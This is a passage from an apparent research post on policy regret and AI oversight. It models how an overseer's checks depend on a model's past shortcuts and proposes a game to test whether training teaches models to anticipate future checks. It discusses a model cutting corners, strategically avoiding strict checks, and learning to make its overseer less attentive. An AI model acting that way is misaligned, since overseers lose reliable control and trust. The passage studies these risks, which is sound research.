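However, this regret also compares the learner and the mentor on the same inputs. Suppose the learner's choices lead to an emergency in which even the mentor would probably fail. The comparison doesn't account for the mentor's ability to avoid the emergency. Low regret on these inputs therefore doesn't guarantee low policy regret.

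Some evidence suggests that language models can learn when to ask. In experiments for *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI agent chose between acting and asking, while its overseer learned when to step in. By the end of all ten successful training runs, the agent asked in at least 97.9% of risky situations and the overseer stepped in at least 98% of the time, both up from about 85%. Interventions remained rare in safe situations. These rates measure only the current decision, so they don't show whether the agent anticipates how its behavior will affect later checks.

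### Where the comparison with real oversight breaks down

The T^{2/3} rate is a worst-case result and doesn't predict how fast a real model would learn. A model might learn much faster, because a real overseer has no reason to produce the carefully designed losses used to prove the lower bound. It might also learn more slowly, because real models have far more than two ways of behaving and often run as many copies at once, which makes it unclear what their "last m actions" are.

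Real overseers may not have limited memory. If developers retrain a monitor on all past data, the monitor has unlimited memory, because the model's first task can still affect how its millionth is checked. But that effect may become very small. Suppose the strictness of the checks equals the share of past tasks on which the model cut corners. One shortcut on the first task then adds 1 to the loss on the second task, 1/2 on the third and 1/3 on the fourth. The total over a million tasks is about 14, so the impossibility proof doesn't apply to this rule.

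The model takes longer to recover from many mistakes. After 1,000 shortcuts in a row, it has to work carefully on 9,000 tasks to bring the share of shortcuts down to 10%, and after 100,000 it needs 900,000 careful tasks. Whether such an overseer's memory is a serious obstacle depends mainly on how early the model starts to behave well.

The comparison also assumes that training reduces policy regret, which neither gradient descent nor reinforcement learning guarantees. If training treats each task as a separate episode, the signal for one task doesn't include the checks on the next. Training may also stop at a policy that is simpler than the best one. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) argues that a simple policy can be preferred to one with lower regret, and gives an example in which stopping at an early checkpoint would have left an agent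 that didn't seek its intended goal. (Regret there means the shortfall from the best policy in a fixed environment.)

An overseer may not want a model to minimize policy regret. Such a model accounts for how its behavior changes later checks, so it may learn to work carefully to avoid strict ones. It may also learn to make its overseer less attentive, if that lowers its losses more. A model trained only on the current task would have less incentive to do either.

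The game of C and D could help test which kind of behavior training produces. Researchers could train a model on a series of tasks with the game's losses, then train another copy with the later penalty reduced from 0.6 to 0.1. Shortcuts are the better long-run choice only in the second version. A model whose choices depend on their effect on later checks should work carefully in the first version and cut corners in the second, while one whose choices depend only on the current loss should cut corners in both.
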